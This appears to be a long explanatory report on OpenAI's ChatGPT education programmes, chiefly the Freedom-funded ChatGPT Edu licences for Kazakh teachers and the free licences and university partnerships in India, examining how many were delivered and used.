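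Freedom also faces a legal risk in the United States. In March 2026, staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the markets regulator, told the company and Turlov that they had preliminarily decided to recommend a civil case over alleged breaches of securities law. The notice is not a formal charge, and both have challenged it. The investigation began in 2021 and concerns matters such as the brokerage's trading and accounting practices, not the education project. A large penalty could leave Freedom with less money to give.

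If Freedom stops paying, the government will have to take over the bill or withdraw a tool that teachers may have built into their work. At the Go price, renewing the 165,000 licences would cost the state about $9 million a year. Giving one to each of the roughly 579,000 teachers in preschools, schools, colleges and universities would cost about $31 million a year. The ministries would negotiate from a stronger position if they asked OpenAI for a renewal price now, while Freedom is still paying.

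## How far has the rollout in Kazakhstan got?

Kazakhstan had probably handed out most of its 165,000 ChatGPT Edu licences by the summer of 2026. The ministries and companies do not seem to have published figures for activation or regular use, so the number of teachers using them is unknown. The Ministry of Education also planned a second batch of 100,000 licences for the second half of the year, but by early December there was no sign that it had arrived. A presidential decree in May started a much broader programme for AI in schools, and by August the president was complaining about how officials had carried it out.

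### Getting an account and using it

Teachers activate their licences on a separate ChatGPT Edu page in BilimClass, Bilim Group's school platform. The page serves all recipients, from preschools to research institutes, according to DKNews.kz. University lecturers therefore seem to use it too, even if their universities don't otherwise use BilimClass. Since every activation goes through BilimClass, Bilim Group should be able to count activations for the whole country.

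The Ministry of Education mainly wants to save teachers time on routine work. According to El.kz, the ministry expects ChatGPT Edu to write lesson plans, help with assignments and tests, and adapt materials for particular pupils. It can also do an initial review of pupils' work and draft feedback, though teachers still decide the grades. The ministry expects it to handle teaching materials in Kazakh, Russian and English, because many teachers work in more than one of these languages.

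A geography teacher preparing a lesson on rivers could ask ChatGPT for a plan that uses the Irtysh as its example, a ten-question test, and an easier version of the test for three pupils who are behind. After the lesson, she could paste in the pupils' answers and get a draft comment on each. She would then have to check the comments and decide the marks herself. This saves time only if the drafts need little correction.

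The ministry is less specific about the lessons themselves. It hopes teachers will use ChatGPT Edu to find simpler explanations and real-life examples, and will replace some textbook recitation with discussions, projects and research.

Reports of how people have used the licences are rare. *Оралда тұңғыш AI-Психология басылымы жарыққа шықты* (Карин, 2026) reports that a new newspaper for school psychologists in Oral, a city in western Kazakhstan, uses ChatGPT Edu to prepare its material. The newspaper covers changes in the law and new working methods for specialists who deal with problems such as bullying. That seems a sensible use, though quite different from the lesson plans and tests the ministry had in mind.

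### How many licences have gone out

Officials and companies have made at least eight statements about delivery in 2026, all concerning licences promised, licences handed out or "access". One covers only the Atyrau region, where about 5,000 teachers had received licences by August, according to Ак Жайык's *От ChatGPT до новых школ*.

| Date in 2026 | Who | Statement | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 January | Science ministry | 165,000 licences will go to the education system | Pledged |
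| 11 March | Ministry of Education, in El.kz | Preschools, schools and colleges have their 100,000 licences | Allocated to institutions |
| May | The Astana Times, interviewing OpenAI's Valerie Focke | 165,000 licences "will be distributed" | Pledged |
| Early June | Digital ministry | 165,000 educators "are being granted access" | In progress |
| 6 June | Science ministry, in Forbes.kz | Institutions, teachers, students and researchers have 165,000 licences | Allocated |
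| August | Atyrau region, in Ак Жайык | About 5,000 teachers have licences | Allocated |
| August | Freedom Holding | More than 160,000 teachers have gained access | Access |
| 19 November | President Tokayev, in Гринько | University teachers have gained access | Access |

The March and May statements appear to conflict, because The Astana Times was still using the future tense for licences the Ministry of Education had already distributed. Most likely, schools and colleges knew by March how many licences they would get, but many teachers could not yet log in. In June, the digital and science ministries also used different tenses. gov.kz's *Kazakhstan entered the TOP 30 countries*, which covers OpenAI's visit that month, gives the digital ministry's version. It still described the recipients as educators, while the science ministry now included students and researchers.

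The Atyrau figure is a useful check on the national ones. If the Ministry of Education had split its 100,000 licences equally among Kazakhstan's 20 regions and major cities, each would have received 5,000. Atyrau's number is consistent with the ministry having distributed nearly all of them by August. But the regions differ a lot in population, and Atyrau could be ahead of the others.

Tokayev made his November statement in a speech to representatives of foreign and Kazakh universities. Гринько's headline describes "all universities" gaining access to ChatGPT Edu, but the article itself describes only university teachers gaining it and gives no number. In the same speech, Tokayev put the number of universities at 132, according to The Astana Times' *Tokayev Sets Goal of Turning Kazakhstan Into Central Asia's Academic Hub* (2026). The 62,800 licences for higher education would average about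 475 per university, so access at every university is quite possible.

Schoolteachers had little time to try the assistant before the summer, because the official launch was still in preparation on 11 March and the school year ends in late May. The autumn term was the first full one in which most of them could have used it, so activation figures for October or November would be much more informative than figures for June.

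### The second 100,000 licences

In March the Ministry of Education planned to connect 200,000 teachers to ChatGPT Edu during 2026, according to El.kz. That would take twice as many licences as it already had, and the ministry does not appear to have announced that the second batch has arrived. Freedom's August total of more than 160,000 matches the number of original licences alone, and Tokayev did not mention an expansion in the part of his November speech about OpenAI.

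Money may be one reason, since Freedom has publicly committed to 165,000 licences and the March plan included no funder for the rest. At the launch price of ChatGPT Go in India, another 100,000 licences would cost about $5.4 million a year.

The ministry may also have decided to wait. It would be sensible to find out how many teachers have opened their licences before ordering 100,000 more. If half the first batch is unused, the ministry could reach tens of thousands of new teachers by reassigning licences, at no extra cost. For now, it has probably reached only half of its 200,000 target.

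### What is known about use

The usage statistics OpenAI presented during its June visit were for the consumer version of ChatGPT. Kazakhstan was among the 30 countries with the highest use per person. About 23 per cent of messages from Kazakh users in March 2026 were about their work, and people aged 18 to 34 sent 72 per cent of all messages, according to gov.kz. Nazarbayev University's *Kazakhstan Ranks Among the World's Top 30 Countries in Per-Capita ChatGPT Usage* attributes about 70 per cent of use to people aged 18 to 24. The government's figure for that group is 36.2 per cent, so the university probably merged two age groups.

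These numbers have little bearing on the licences, though they give some reason to expect uneven use among teachers, many of whom are over 35. They also suggest that some younger teachers already had personal accounts when their Edu licences arrived, and these teachers might have no strong reason to switch.

The best evidence on teachers comes from a survey of 7,223 of them in 20 regions. Sholpan Karinova, a secretary of Amanat, long the country's ruling party, published the results in a state newspaper on 10 June 2026 (Каринова, *Учителя готовы к переменам*). Of the teachers surveyed, 47.9 per cent already used AI tools to plan lessons, and 45.7 per cent turned to AI, as well as to colleagues, for ideas and professional support.

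The survey asked about AI in general, so ChatGPT Edu could account for only part of this use. If 47.9 per cent of the country's roughly 406,000 schoolteachers plan lessons with AI, that is about 194,000 people, almost twice the number of licences for preschools, schools and colleges combined. At least 94,000 of them would then be using something else, such as a free account or another company's product.

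The reliability of these percentages depends on how the organisers recruited teachers, which is unclear. A random sample of 7,223 would have a margin of error of only about 1.2 percentage points. But if the organisers sent out a link and took whoever replied, teachers interested in AI were probably more likely to answer. The survey also came a few weeks after a presidential decree on AI in schools, so teachers may have given the answers they thought were wanted. More than 93 per cent said they were ready to use new methods and tools, which is so high that politeness may have played a part.

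The answers about risks are more convincing because they run against the official enthusiasm:

| Worry or difficulty | Share of teachers |
|---|---|
| Pupils will become less independent | 61.5% |
| Pupils' critical thinking will weaken | 58% |
| AI threatens academic honesty | 54.2% |
| It is hard to tell whether a pupil used AI | Nearly half |

Каринова also reports that teachers who use AI actively are much more likely to set tasks at different levels of difficulty. She takes this as a sign that AI helps teachers attend to individual children, though keen teachers may simply be more likely to do both. Between 71 and 77 per cent of teachers regularly adapt tasks, whatever their length of service.

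Local usage figures are even harder to interpret. *Не подсказка, а инструмент* (Тихонова, 2026) reports that the education department in Almaty, the largest city, counted more than 200,000 people in the school system who use AI platforms, "including Gemini, NotebookLM and Canva". The total must include many pupils. The list was not meant to be complete, but the absence of ChatGPT Edu is a little surprising in July 2026, after the science ministry had declared all 165,000 licences delivered.

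### Training

Far more Kazakh teachers have had some training in AI than have a ChatGPT Edu licence. El.kz's *How AI to be integrated into Kazakhstan's schools* reports that more than 350,000 had completed a course on using AI in teaching by the time the government was preparing its school pilots. The Ministry of Education has 100,000 licences, so at least 250,000 of these teachers do not have one, and the course was evidently about AI in general.

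It is also unclear how much those teachers learned. If all 350,000 worked in schools, they would make up 86 per cent of schoolteachers. Yet in Каринова's survey, more than 41 per cent of respondents named AI as the subject in which they most wanted further training, making it the most popular choice. Both figures would make sense if the training was a short introductory course. Teachers may have learned what a chatbot is and now want to know how to plan a chemistry lesson with one.

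Training linked directly to OpenAI has reached fewer, more senior people, at least in the events that the ministries publicised. An OpenAI delegation held meetings and practical workshops with officials, universities and businesses in Astana and Almaty from 2 to 5 June. The Astana sessions covered introducing AI into organisations, its effects on the world economy, and education in an age of AI agents. The audience in Almaty the next day was the heads of universities and research institutes, according to Forbes.kz. Bilim UpSkill, a training initiative of Bilim Group, organised the visit.

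Beginning with rectors makes some sense because they can order their departments to use or avoid a new tool, but a workshop for rectors does not help a primary school teacher in a village. Neither OpenAI nor the ministries seem to have reported how many teachers attended the regular sessions planned from January.

The Ministry of Education has also issued recommendations with ready-made scenarios for using digital services in lessons, according to Orda.kz's *ChatGPT Among AI Tools Recommended for School Lessons in Kazakhstan*. The recommended services include ChatGPT, Canva, NotebookLM and Google Lens. Teachers can follow most of this advice with free tools, so it may help the four-fifths of teachers outside universities who have no Edu licence more than those who have one.

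### The decree of May 2026

On 12 May 2026 Tokayev signed a decree on bringing AI into secondary education. It ordered the government to draw up a plan for 2026–2029 covering personalised learning, digital infrastructure, teacher training and the protection of pupils' data, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Adopts Decree to Introduce AI into Secondary Education System* (2026). Officials are also to use recommendations from Kai-Fu Lee, an AI investor who once ran Google China. One aim is to narrow the quality gap between urban and rural schools.

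The deadlines were tight. Officials had less than four months to do everything before the school year began on 1 September.

| Deadline | Task | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Propose a pilot project | Officials selected 500 schools for a pilot and checked their readiness |
| 1 July | Approve the plan for 2026–2029 | The ministry had drafted it; the date of approval is unclear |
| 1 August | Equip the pilot schools, connect them to fast internet and prepare regional plans | On 29 July Almaty was promising its plan "before the start of the school year" |
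| 1 September | Approve national standards for AI in schools and a plan for teachers' professional development | Both were still due in the last days of August |

In late August Tokayev told the annual conference of educators that the government had not properly carried out the decree before the new school year. He called this "a major shortcoming" and demanded urgent measures to regulate how children and teachers use AI, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Tokayev Criticizes Delays in Kazakhstan's School AI Rollout* (2026). He did not say which deadlines officials had missed. The regional plans may have been among them, since Almaty seems to have been running late with its own despite having more resources than most places.

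Tokayev was criticising the government's work on standards, plans and pilot schools, not ChatGPT Edu. The ChatGPT Edu licences came from an agreement signed six months before the decree, and they also cover preschools, colleges and universities. According to 365info.kz's *ИИ-ассистент для учителей и цифровые уроки* (2026), he looked at another AI assistant for teachers, WONK, at the same conference, so he does not seem to have been annoyed by such assistants in general.

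The delays could still affect teachers who have a licence. The national standards are to cover AI-generated teaching materials, assessment and academic integrity. Teachers would consult them to find out, for example, whether ChatGPT may comment on a graded essay and whether they must tell parents if it did. It is unclear whether the government approved the standards by 1 September.

The pilot for small rural schools did start on time. It began on 1 September in ten schools in the Pavlodar and Kyzylorda regions, as Astana TV reported in *Қазақстанда ауыл мектептеріне арналған ұлттық ЖИ-білім беру платформасының пилоттық жобасы іске қосылды* (2026). Fourth-graders there use AI in mathematics, their native language, digital literacy and a course on AI itself. They work on a national platform that sets each child individual tasks and is apparently separate from ChatGPT Edu.

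Officials planned to expand the pilot to 50 schools in November and then add 300 more, in January 2027 according to The Times of Central Asia or May 2027 according to El.kz. The total would be about 350 schools, fewer than the 500 that officials selected, so some may have failed the check or be waiting for a later stage. The pupils are about ten years old, and the decree does not set an age limit. UNESCO recommends a minimum age of 13 for using generative AI independently, though supervised work in class may not count as independent use.

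### Internet access

All 227 state schools in Almaty have high-speed internet, according to the city's education department. The government could not assume the same of the 500 pilot schools, so it checked their connection quality, staff and general readiness. The decree gave officials until August to provide stable high-speed access. Of the pilot schools, 250 were small, 150 were ordinary secondary schools and 100 belonged to Keleshek, a national programme of new school buildings. Poor connections are most likely in the small rural schools, which the decree is meant to help most.

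Slow internet at school may limit the use of ChatGPT during lessons more than preparation for them, unless the teacher's home connection is equally bad. Teachers can plan lessons with ChatGPT Edu at home or on a phone, and a few pages of text need very little bandwidth. The rural pilot is more demanding because a whole class has to be online at once.

### How good is ChatGPT's Kazakh?

An assistant that writes clumsy Kazakh would be much less useful in schools that teach in Kazakh, even if its Russian were excellent. Teachers there would have to correct the language of every worksheet before giving it to children, and would lose much of the time the assistant was supposed to save them.

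OpenAI and Qazaq Tili, an international association for the Kazakh language, have built a set of tests for AI models, which Qazaq Tili's president, Rauan Kenzhekhanuly, presented on 3 September 2026. The tests cover grammar, natural speech, proverbs, academic and literary translation, children's literature, safety and ethnography, according to The Astana Times' *ChatGPT's Kazakh Language Push Shows Why AI Must Go Beyond English* (2026). A separate test has 500 questions about Kazakh history, traditions and culture.

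The developers wrote the tests in Kazakh from the start. A translated English test could have shown whether a model understands Kazakh sentences, but it would have missed many of the mistakes that a Kazakh reader notices first. For example, a model might translate an English proverb word for word instead of using the Kazakh one, producing a sentence that no Kazakh speaker would say even though every word is correct.

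The partners are also collecting Kazakh text that could be used to train models. They have gathered 14 billion tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model processes. More than 10 billion of these came, with permission, from archives, museums, libraries and other sources. The material covers several periods of the language and includes science, law, medicine and children's books. This should help, because the internet has far less Kazakh than English or Russian, so models have had less to learn from.

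The September presentation did not include scores for ChatGPT, so readers cannot tell from it how good the model's Kazakh is now or whether it has improved. OpenAI's Rachel Brown said in a lecture at Nazarbayev University that Kazakh is one of the fastest-growing languages on ChatGPT, but fast growth is easier from a small base, and people may put up with awkward Kazakh if the answer is useful. OpenAI and Qazaq Tili could settle much of this by running the finished tests on the model that teachers use and publishing the results next to those for Russian.

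## What did OpenAI offer teachers in India, and what was delivered?

In August 2025 OpenAI promised to distribute about 500,000 free ChatGPT licences to Indian teachers and students within six months. Neither OpenAI nor its Indian partners seem to have published how many people received one. No figure appears to be public for how many licences were promised or delivered to teachers in government schools. The best-documented case is one private school in Bangalore, where more than 350 teachers took OpenAI's training and got free ChatGPT Go.

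The free licences also lost most of their value within a few months, because from 4 November 2025 anyone in India could sign up for a free year of ChatGPT Go, the plan that students and lecturers at technical colleges were getting for six months. OpenAI seems to have made more progress in higher education, where it announced more than 100,000 ChatGPT Edu licences in February 2026.

### The three channels

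The education ministry was to help distribute the Learning Accelerator's licences to government schools, AICTE to technical colleges, and the Association for Reinventing School Education (ARISE) to its private member schools. OpenAI gave a single total number of licences for all three partners, and only AICTE's share is public.

| | Education ministry | AICTE | ARISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recipients** | Teachers in government schools, classes 1 to 12 | Students and lecturers at technical colleges | Teachers in private member schools |
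| **Product** | ChatGPT, plan not named | ChatGPT Go | ChatGPT, plan not named |
| **Number promised** | Not published | 150,000 | Not published |
| **Duration** | Six months, according to Rediff | Six months | Six months, according to Rediff |
| **Payer** | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| **Number delivered** | Not published | Not published | Not published |

AICTE's 150,000 licences are almost certainly part of the half million, since AICTE was one of the three named partners and signed its agreement less than two weeks after the launch. That leaves about 350,000 for schools. India has roughly ten million schoolteachers, so the remaining licences would cover at most 3 or 4 per cent of them. Kazakhstan's 100,000 licences, by comparison, cover almost one in five teachers outside universities.

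Accounts differ on whether pupils in government schools would also get licences. Rediff lists "students and teachers" in classes 1 to 12, but OpenAI mentions only teachers. OpenAI is probably right, since the scheme is its own and children in class 1 are about six, which is very young for a ChatGPT account.

The promise to government schools was also the vaguest of the three commitments. AICTE signed a memorandum of understanding that specified the number of licenses and a duration. For the ministry, OpenAI wrote only that it was "committing to provide" access, and the ministry was to help find schools where ChatGPT could improve lesson planning and pupils' engagement. Shukla (2025), in *AICTE partners with OpenAI to provide 1.5 lakh free ChatGPT Go licenses*, relied on OpenAI's website to describe the ministry's part in the scheme. State governments run most of India's government schools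 and employ their teachers, so OpenAI would probably have needed agreements with individual states to reach teachers in large numbers.

The licences were to come with training courses, designed by OpenAI and each partner, on how to use AI effectively and responsibly. The partners would also promote study mode, a setting in which ChatGPT takes a student through a problem with questions and hints. OpenAI said GPT-5 had improved significantly on tests of Indian languages, but gave no scores. Performance in these languages matters most for government schools, where many teachers work in Hindi, Tamil or another Indian language.

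### What AICTE agreed

The AICTE agreement is the only part of the scheme with published terms. OpenAI would supply 150,000 ChatGPT Go licences, starting with a pilot of 5,000 to find problems before the national rollout. It would also open its online training site, OpenAI Academy, to the colleges and run courses for lecturers, who would then train their colleagues. AICTE would choose the colleges, help people get access, and run publicity campaigns to encourage use, according to Rising Kashmir.

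The licences were mainly for colleges in "tier-2 and tier-3" cities, which are smaller than metropolises such as Delhi and Mumbai. Shukla adds that the colleges were public. If so, the agreement left out the private colleges that train many of India's engineers, even though OpenAI had spoken of technical institutes nationwide.

Six months of ChatGPT Go costs 2,394 rupees at the normal price of 399 rupees a month, so the full batch of 150,000 licences would have a retail value of 359 million rupees, or about $4.1 million at 88 rupees to the dollar. OpenAI's actual cost was probably much lower. Many recipients would never have bought a subscription, so OpenAI lost little revenue from them, and people who never activate a licence cost almost nothing to serve.

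The six-month free period was short for a college. A lecturer who got a licence in October would have had it for the rest of one semester and part of the next, and would have lost it before teaching the same course again. AICTE's chairman, T.G. Sitharam, recommended that OpenAI extend the period for the benefit of students and lecturers. There is no sign that OpenAI did so for AICTE's licences in particular, but two months later it offered everyone in India a 12-month free period.

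The two parties also agreed to track usage together, assess learning outcomes and write case studies. If they tracked usage, they should know roughly how many of the 150,000 licences people activated and how many students were still using ChatGPT Go in the sixth month.

### OpenAI's reasons for giving licences away

OpenAI's vice-president for education, Leah Belsky, told reporters at the launch that the company was focused on access and training and was not looking to make money from the free licences "as of now". According to Rediff, she hoped OpenAI could give 500,000 people access to ChatGPT, with an emphasis on educators, learn how they used it, and then repeat elsewhere what worked. OHeraldo's *OpenAI Offers 500,000 Free ChatGPT Licences in India* reported that OpenAI also called India a "lighthouse" for its worldwide education strategy.

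Belsky said "as of now", so she did not rule out a later "paid education push", although OHeraldo's headline said OpenAI had. Within six months, OpenAI announced partnerships with Indian universities for ChatGPT Edu, which is normally a paid product. In August 2026 it also announced advertisements for adults on the Free and Go plans in India, as Prokerala's *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* reported. The advertisements appear below ChatGPT's answers.

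Belsky's statement is consistent with this, since a teacher with a free licence in late 2025 paid nothing and, as far as is clear, saw no advertisements. But giving half a million people a better version of ChatGPT for six months is also an ordinary way to find customers. OpenAI could expect some of them to pay afterwards or recommend the product to their college. Teachers are especially valuable because each one influences many students.

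### What reached teachers

OpenAI's six-month period ended on 25 February 2026. A week earlier, at an AI summit in Delhi, the company had launched a broader national programme called OpenAI for India. In the announcement, OpenAI gave figures for weekly ChatGPT users in India (more than 100 million) and ChatGPT Edu licences for higher education, but did not report progress on the half million free licences.

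On 25 February, OpenAI published *How a Bangalore school is training teachers for the AI era* (2026). According to the article, more than 350 teachers at Delhi Public School Bangalore North had completed OpenAI's introductory course, ChatGPT Foundations for Teachers, and had free access to ChatGPT Go. The training had started in 2025. One English teacher, Lakshita Rai, said her pupils had to produce work that was more imaginative and logical than ChatGPT's.

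The school's own analysis found that many of the teachers who took the course were using ChatGPT for teaching and planning, and that many reported no difficulties, but "many" could mean 100 teachers or 300. The article is OpenAI's account of its own course, at a school whose principal is enthusiastic about it. It shows that a well-organised private school can train a large staff in a few months, but it is a poor guide to what would happen in a village school with three teachers.

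It is also unclear whether this school belongs to the half-million-licence scheme. The article does not mention ARISE, and by November 2025 the school's teachers could have signed up for the free year of ChatGPT Go that was open to everyone. Even if all 350 licences came through ARISE, they would be 0.1 per cent of the 350,000 left for schools.

Dhruvaraj reported in September 2026 that Raghav Gupta, OpenAI's head of education for the region, was still using the same example more than six months later. The report has no figures for government school teachers, AICTE's students or ARISE as a whole.

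| Part of the scheme | What is public by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Government school teachers | No count of licences promised, issued, activated or in regular use |
| AICTE colleges | 150,000 licences promised and a pilot of 5,000 planned; no count of licences issued |
| ARISE schools | No count; one private school with 350 trained teachers may or may not belong to the scheme |
| Teachers trained | No national total |
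| States taking part | None named |

AICTE's notices and the education ministry's answers in parliament do not seem to fill these gaps. An overlooked document could still contain a count, and OpenAI may have handed out licences quietly. But it seems more likely that the government school channel started small, started late or never started, because a scheme that had reached hundreds of thousands of government teachers would probably have left more traces, such as instructions from a state education department or reports of a minister handing over the first licence.

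At least one state has turned to a competitor. Bihar, one of India's largest and poorest, has finalised an agreement with Google to train its teachers in AI, according to Free Press Journal's *Bihar Finalises Google MoU To Train Teachers In AI* (2026).

OpenAI has disclosed more about Kazakhstan than about India. OpenAI (2026) reported in May that more than 84,000 Kazakh educators had completed training in AI and that 44,000 active educators had sent 1.5 million prompts in the first month of ChatGPT Edu. The Kazakh ministries and Freedom have not given usage figures in their own statements. OpenAI's figures amount to about 34 prompts per active educator, with active educators equal to 27 per cent of the 165,000 licences. OpenAI did not define "active" or say which month it meant, and use in the first month partly reflects curiosity.

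The difference between the two countries may simply be because Kazakhstan's figures came from OpenAI's progress report on Education for Countries, of which India is not a member, and because the AICTE licences have no dashboard like ChatGPT Edu's. However, OpenAI runs those subscriptions and should be able to count how many people redeemed one.

### A free year for everyone

On 28 October 2025, two months into the Learning Accelerator, OpenAI announced that it would give a free year of ChatGPT Go to all users in India who signed up during a limited period starting on 4 November. Its first developer event in the country, in Bengaluru (Bangalore), was also on 4 November, according to The Hitavada's *OpenAI's big bet on India* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Giving Away Year of Free ChatGPT to Lure More India Users* (2025) described the offer as a bid for a market of 1.4 billion people, where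 Google and Perplexity also had free offers.

New users and people on the Free plan could get the free year of ChatGPT Go, and OpenAI could end the offer at any time, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT Go now free for one year in India* (2025). Subscribers had to enter a bank card or link UPI, India's instant bank payment system. After 12 months, OpenAI would charge them 399 rupees a month unless they cancelled, according to The Week's *ChatGPT Go 1-year free trial for Indian users comes with THIS catch* (2025).

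This made the AICTE licence look meagre:

| | AICTE licence | Public offer from 4 November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Plan** | ChatGPT Go | ChatGPT Go |
| **Free period** | 6 months | 12 months |
| **Normal price of that period** | 2,394 rupees | 4,788 rupees |
| **Who could get it** | Students and lecturers at chosen colleges | Anyone in India who signed up in time |
| **Payment details** | Not stated | Required |
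| **Afterwards** | Not stated | 399 rupees a month unless cancelled |

A lecturer who received an AICTE licence on 1 October 2025 would have lost it at the end of March 2026. A colleague at the same college who was not on its list, but signed up for the public offer on 4 November, would have kept ChatGPT Go until November 2026. The official scheme would have given the first lecturer access about five weeks earlier but left her worse off from April, unless she could still join the public offer in spring.

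Few people can have had even that head start. The AICTE agreement dates from early September, and the pilot of 5,000 licences had to come before the national rollout. If the pilot took a month or two, most of the other 145,000 licences became available around the same time as the free year, or later.

The AICTE licence may still have been better for students who had no bank card or worried about forgetting to cancel, because colleges handed it out and it expired on its own. That depends on whether the licence required payment details, which the announcements do not mention. The training was also useful, and it became a larger part of the scheme's value once the software was free for everyone.

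The free year also makes the results of the Learning Accelerator harder to measure. After 4 November, a teacher using ChatGPT Go might have received it from AICTE or ARISE, taken the public offer or paid for it. A survey that found many Indian teachers on ChatGPT Go would therefore provide little evidence about the half million licences. OpenAI's promise to government school teachers had included training, and those most likely to sign up for the public offer were already interested in AI. OpenAI could still argue that the offer fulfilled the promise, since any government school teacher with a bank account could sign up.

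The first of these free years ended on 4 November 2026, according to Business Today's *Your free ChatGPT Go year may end soon* (2026). In December, Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026) was still reminding readers to cancel if they did not want to pay. A full year at the normal price costs 4,788 rupees, or about $54. Some subscribers who try to leave have reportedly been offered a price of 99 rupees a month for three months. According to Kanchwala's *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99*, the offer may appear after they complain about the price and choose Google's Gemini as their alternative in a survey.

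Many teachers have little reason to pay, because the Free plan now includes unlimited everyday text chats, which are enough to draft a lesson plan or a test. Teachers who upload many documents or make a lot of images would notice the loss of ChatGPT Go more. Paying 399 rupees for Go does not remove advertisements, which both plans can carry in India.

### ChatGPT Edu in universities

OpenAI's higher education partnerships look more substantial than its school scheme, but it is unclear how many licences were delivered. OpenAI wrote in its February 2026 announcement that it was "providing" more than 100,000 ChatGPT Edu licences. According to Careers360's *OpenAI partners with IIT Delhi, IIM Ahmedabad, others to build AI-ready talent* (2026), a news agency report from the same day, the partnerships would support more than 100,000 students, lecturers and staff "over the next year", so the number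 was probably a target for February 2027. When Gupta repeated it in September, he may have been restating the size of the agreements, and the institutions may not have allocated all the licences.

The named institutions have also reached different stages:

| Institution | Field | What the partnership covers | In Gupta's list of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian Institute of Management (IIM) Ahmedabad | Business | ChatGPT Edu for all students, lecturers and staff; AI in courses from finance to public policy; OpenAI certificates | Yes |
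| All India Institute of Medical Sciences (AIIMS), New Delhi | Medicine | AI in medical education and clinical training; a proposed teaching hub | Yes |
| Manipal Academy of Higher Education | Many subjects | Research across subjects, AI literacy, OpenAI certificates | Yes |
| University of Petroleum and Energy Studies (UPES) | Many subjects | AI in engineering, business, design, law and health | Yes |
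| Pearl Academy | Design and fashion | AI in design, branding and digital media | Yes |
| Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Delhi | Engineering | "Potential" access for the whole campus; briefings for lecturers | No |
| IIM Indore | Business | No details | Yes |
| DIT University | Many subjects | No details | Yes |

IIT Delhi is the clearest example of a partnership that may not yet have produced licences. In February its director spoke of exploring access to ChatGPT Edu, but the institute was not on OpenAI's list that day or on Gupta's list in September. AIIMS is listed among the institutes with licences, but the hub there was only a proposal. The AIIMS director wanted the hub to set quality standards and safety rules so that AI would strengthen doctors' judgement.

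IIM Ahmedabad seems to have gone furthest towards universal access. Kanchwala reports in *'Students Using AI As A Shortcut Or Cheating Tool Is Worrisome'* that Gupta said the institute regarded itself as the country's leading one and wanted its graduates able to work with AI as soon as they joined a company. Business schools are small, so most of the 100,000 licences are presumably for larger universities such as Manipal and UPES.

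The plans for these partnerships include ChatGPT accounts for students, help with setting them up, guidance for each discipline, and rules on responsible use that fit the institution's own policies. Lecturers are to bring ChatGPT into ordinary academic work such as coding, data analysis, simulations and case studies. This approach is closer to Kazakhstan's plan than to the free licences, which gave people a consumer subscription and some training.

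These licences are still a tiny part of ChatGPT use in India. OpenAI counted more than 100 million weekly users there in February 2026, so 100,000 ChatGPT Edu accounts would be one for every thousand users. The great majority of Indian students and teachers who use ChatGPT must be on personal accounts. On 20 November 2026, OpenAI opened applications for another free personal plan, 12 months of ChatGPT Plus for researchers in India, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI offers 12 months of free ChatGPT Plus to researchers in India* (2026).

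### Who pays for the Edu licences

The institutions probably pay OpenAI for ChatGPT Edu, but neither side confirmed this in the announcements. OpenAI did not describe these licences as free or name a sponsor, whereas Belsky spoke openly about the lack of revenue when OpenAI gave licences away in August 2025. OpenAI may have given the first institutions a free period or a large discount, because well-known customers such as IIM Ahmedabad and AIIMS help it win others.

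The price is not public either. At the price of ChatGPT Go, 100,000 licences would cost about 479 million rupees a year, or $5.4 million. Students would ultimately pay part of this at private universities, which depend heavily on fees, and taxpayers would pay part of it at public institutes such as AIIMS.

If the institutions do pay, their licences are better evidence of demand than the free ones, because a university that pays for ChatGPT Edu has a reason to check whether people use it and can leave when the contract ends. Kazakhstan's universities received their licences from a sponsor, so they have less reason to check. India's arrangement also does not depend on one company's goodwill, but poor colleges in small towns, which AICTE had wanted to help, may never be able to join.

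### Why schools are more cautious

Gupta said in June 2026 that schools in India mainly worried about the misuse of AI, because teachers and heads expected pupils to let ChatGPT do their homework. He agreed that this was a real problem and that using AI as a shortcut would harm pupils' learning. According to Kanchwala, Gupta said universities had moved on to discussing better teaching and preparing students for work. Lecturers told him they could now update their courses more easily and replace 30-year-old case studies.

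This is plausible, and Gupta deserves credit for not dismissing the schools' fears. But it explains caution about pupils using ChatGPT better than caution about teachers using it. The government school licences were for teachers, who would use them mainly to plan lessons. A head teacher could ban ChatGPT for homework and still let staff draft worksheets with it. Some may not separate the two, though, and teachers who suspect pupils of using ChatGPT to write essays may be less willing to take a training course on it.

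Schools also have practical reasons to move more slowly than universities. Most of their pupils are children, so parents have a say and the rules on data are stricter. A university can sign one contract for thousands of adults and has staff to manage the accounts, while a small government school usually has neither the budget nor an IT department. OpenAI also doesn't offer an equivalent in India of ChatGPT for Teachers, its free plan for American schools.

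Internet access is another obstacle. Only 63.5 per cent of Indian schools had a working connection in 2024–25, and rural government schools were far behind private schools in cities, according to official data cited by Education for All in India. Teachers without a connection at school can plan lessons on their own phones, as many probably do, but it is harder for them to take an online course together at school or use ChatGPT in front of a class.

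Gupta himself argued that handing out access was not enough. He told Dhruvaraj that institutions were more likely to adopt AI usefully when teachers had the confidence and skill to decide how it was used in their classrooms. By that standard, the number of teachers who finished a course would measure the Learning Accelerator better than the number of licences, and OpenAI could publish that number before the IIT Madras research has results.

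## How does OpenAI approach national education systems?

OpenAI works with governments mainly through Education for Countries, a programme that combines ChatGPT Edu with teacher training and research. It usually gives teachers access first and school pupils later. A private sponsor pays in Kazakhstan, OpenAI funds the free licences in India and the United States, individual departments pay at the University of Tartu, and a national programme pays in Estonia. OpenAI presumably hopes that many of these users will move to paid contracts, but there is little evidence yet of how many do. A ministry that has built ChatGPT into its logins, training and guidance would need much longer to switch to a rival assistant than a single teacher, who can do so in an afternoon.

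### Education for Countries

OpenAI launched Education for Countries in Davos on 21 January 2026 as part of OpenAI for Countries, its wider programme for governments. George Osborne, a former British finance minister, leads the wider programme, which also covers data centres, health, cybersecurity and start-ups. An agreement about schools may therefore be the first of several that a government signs with the company.

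In the launch text, OpenAI (2026) offered members access to ChatGPT Edu, which they could adapt to local teaching priorities. It also offered to help with national studies of how AI affects learning and teachers' productivity. Teachers and students would get training and certificates in AI skills, and governments and researchers would share their experience in a network.

By May, OpenAI had added Codex, its coding agent, and its API, which lets developers build OpenAI's models into their own software. It also wrote that deployments "begin as research partnerships", but in Kazakhstan, schools and universities received licences while research on the effects was still only planned.

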